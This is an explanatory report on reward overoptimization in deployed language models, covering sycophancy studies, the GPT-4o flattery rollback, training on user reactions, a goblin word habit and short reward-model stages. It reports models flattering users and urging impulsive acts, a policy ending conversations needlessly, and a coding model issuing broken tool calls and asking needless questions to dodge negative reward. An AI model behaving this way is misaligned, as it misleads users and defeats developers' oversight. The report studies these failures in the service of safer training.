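An assistant is sycophantic if it seeks a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, then compared the scores of different replies. A convincing sycophantic reply scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but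 for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. The team had used a similar reward model to choose each sycophantic reply from 4,096 samples, so these rates don't apply to ordinary replies.

Sycophancy sometimes fell with more optimization. With best-of-n on up to 32 samples (2.5 nats), replies became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During the RL that produced Claude 2, however, the policy repeated users' mistakes more often and tailored its feedback more to what users wanted to hear. The two tests used different starting policies and prompts, so the difference may not be due to the optimization method.

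The policy was already sycophantic before RL began, so the reward model was not the only cause. But the reward model could have done more to reduce the sycophancy. When the team put a request for truthful replies before each conversation the reward model scored, best-of-n consistently selected less sycophantic replies.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Base models rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every checkpoint with further training did so to some extent. That training includes imitation of example answers as well as preference optimization, so this contrast alone doesn't show that learned rewards are the cause.

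### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

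This can happen without any single reward getting worse. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and the user-feedback reward scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight and the user-feedback reward has 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training will make flattery more common.

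Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

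The A/B test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the rollback, that it focused too much on short-term feedback and plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The incident shows that a proxy can fail as a measure of quality even when users approve of the results, much as raters in controlled studies approved of wrong answers. OpenAI published no curve of reward, sycophancy or quality during training, so outsiders can't tell where quality peaked or whether an earlier checkpoint would have been better than the old model. Stopping training earlier would have helped if such a checkpoint existed, but if the new combination of rewards did harm from the start, OpenAI would have had to change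 the rewards.

### Training on users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) comes closest to measuring how different amounts of optimization affect real users. It used a reward model for "Love" reactions, which users can leave on an assistant's messages. A production test randomly assigned users to a baseline policy or to a policy trained with a moderate or high weight on this reward. Each of the three policies answered at least a million prompts.

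The moderate version received Love reactions 9.7% more often than the baseline, and the heavily optimized one 28% more often. But the heavily optimized version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Developers could not detect this problem from the rate of Love reactions, because the reward model was meant to raise that rate. A separate measure, such as the share of users who finished what they had come to do, might have risen and then fallen.

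Some developers have tried basing the reward directly on users' reactions, without a reward model. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a deployed video recommendation system, argues that this reduces reward hacking because the feedback reflects users' real preferences. In one set of A/B results, direct feedback raised watch time by 0.610% and video views by 0.647%, compared with 0.537% and 0.505% for a reward model. These differences are small and may have other causes. The system's earlier version, which relied on a reward model, could generate training samples for only 1% of users.

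Direct feedback from users doesn't prevent exploitation either. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses to versions already in production. According to a summary of the post on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the model learned to issue broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. The summary also reports that users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The same training can therefore produce both improvements and exploits, and an average over all users can hide the exploits.

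### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a much less harmful habit to one of the company's rewards. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

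OpenAI then compared RL training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets audited, a preference nobody had intended. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a trained reward model or from a language model given scoring instructions, but either could have such a bias. In the experiments that planted biases in an AI judge, policies also learned to use the words the judge favoured.

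OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy personality favored creature words and applied only when the prompt specified that personality, yet these words increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without that prompt. A policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a reward for one style can affect the others.

Reusing outputs as training data may have reinforced the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data that GPT-5.5 learned to imitate, along with suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company had to add an instruction against the habit to its coding tool, Codex.

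This case shows how a small, accidental bias in a reward can become a visible habit in a model and outlast the product feature that developers created the reward for. OpenAI did not report any loss of overall quality, so the case doesn't demonstrate overoptimization. The company says one goblin in an answer may even be charming. But the same process could spread a more harmful bias, which might be harder for developers to find than an unusual word.

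### Keeping learned rewards to short stages

Other developers have tried to limit the damage by using learned rewards sparingly. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say that they used no neural reward models to score either final answers or individual steps in reasoning tasks. They had found such models susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale RL, and retraining them would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. Instead, programs checked mathematical answers and ran tests on code. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only with these rule-based rewards, went through 10,400 steps of RL.

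DeepSeek still needed reward models for open-ended requests. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs labelled by another of its language models, and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers to reduce length bias. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final RL stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer might lead to reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek relied on human-written or human-checked examples and limited RL to hundreds of steps.

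The report includes a graph in which reward from the helpfulness model rises while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. Major developers have rarely published evidence of this pattern. But the reward model scored general helpfulness, whereas Codeforces tests programming. The policy may have become worse at programming but more helpful in other ways, so the graph doesn't show that helpfulness itself had peaked.

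The short final stage seems to have avoided this loss. Over all 1,700 steps, the model's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, and its score on ArenaHard, a test in which GPT-4 judges open-ended answers, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The ArenaHard gain may overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek used that test's prompt format to label the reward model's training pairs, and training may therefore have favoured answers that suit this style of judging.

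In Amazon's *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe for training a 106-billion-parameter model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) placed training against a learned reward model last of eight stages to shorten the policy's exposure to a reward it could exploit. They also reduced positive scores for overlong answers and released the checkpoint from iteration 29. During this final stage, the win rate on the newer version of ArenaHard rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Results on the other benchmarks they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

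The choice of prompts mattered too. Training on one unfiltered set made the policy worse at coding and following instructions. Another set covered more varied tasks, but the reward model could not score them reliably, and scientific reasoning declined. The team also monitored reward on prompts kept out of training, but it scored them with the same reward model used for training, so this check could reveal only overfitting to the training prompts.

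*MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes another reasoning model, reports that its generative reward model favoured long answers. The team tried more varied training data, adversarial examples and changes to the reward model's architecture, but tests before RL often failed to predict whether the length bias would return. The team therefore monitored length throughout RL and recalibrated the reward model as soon as the policy started to exploit the bias. This supports the earlier finding that a reward model's accuracy on fixed data is a poor guide to how well it will withstand optimization. The recalibration addressed a bias that the team already knew about and could easily measure.

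### Which failures come to light

These reports are more reliable about what happened than about why. OpenAI had little reason to invent the failure of its GPT-4o update, and millions of people could see the result. Its explanation is harder to check because outsiders don't have access to the rewards or checkpoints. OpenAI published that explanation within a week of the rollback and called it an early assessment. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI has not reported retraining the model with each change removed separately.

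The goblin case provides stronger evidence of cause because OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks and tracked the habit with and without the Nerdy prompt. The Love-reaction experiment was stronger in its design, which assigned users at random and changed the weight of one reward.

Public reports also overrepresent failures that users can recognize. People quickly notice flattery or a repeated word, but a user who believes a convincing false answer won't report it. Developers also choose which incidents to publish and seldom describe uneventful releases in as much detail, so nobody can use these cases to estimate how often deployed models are overoptimized. A developer could estimate this by saving checkpoints from every major training run, including those that seemed to go well, and having independent experts compare the checkpoints' answers without knowing which checkpoint came later.
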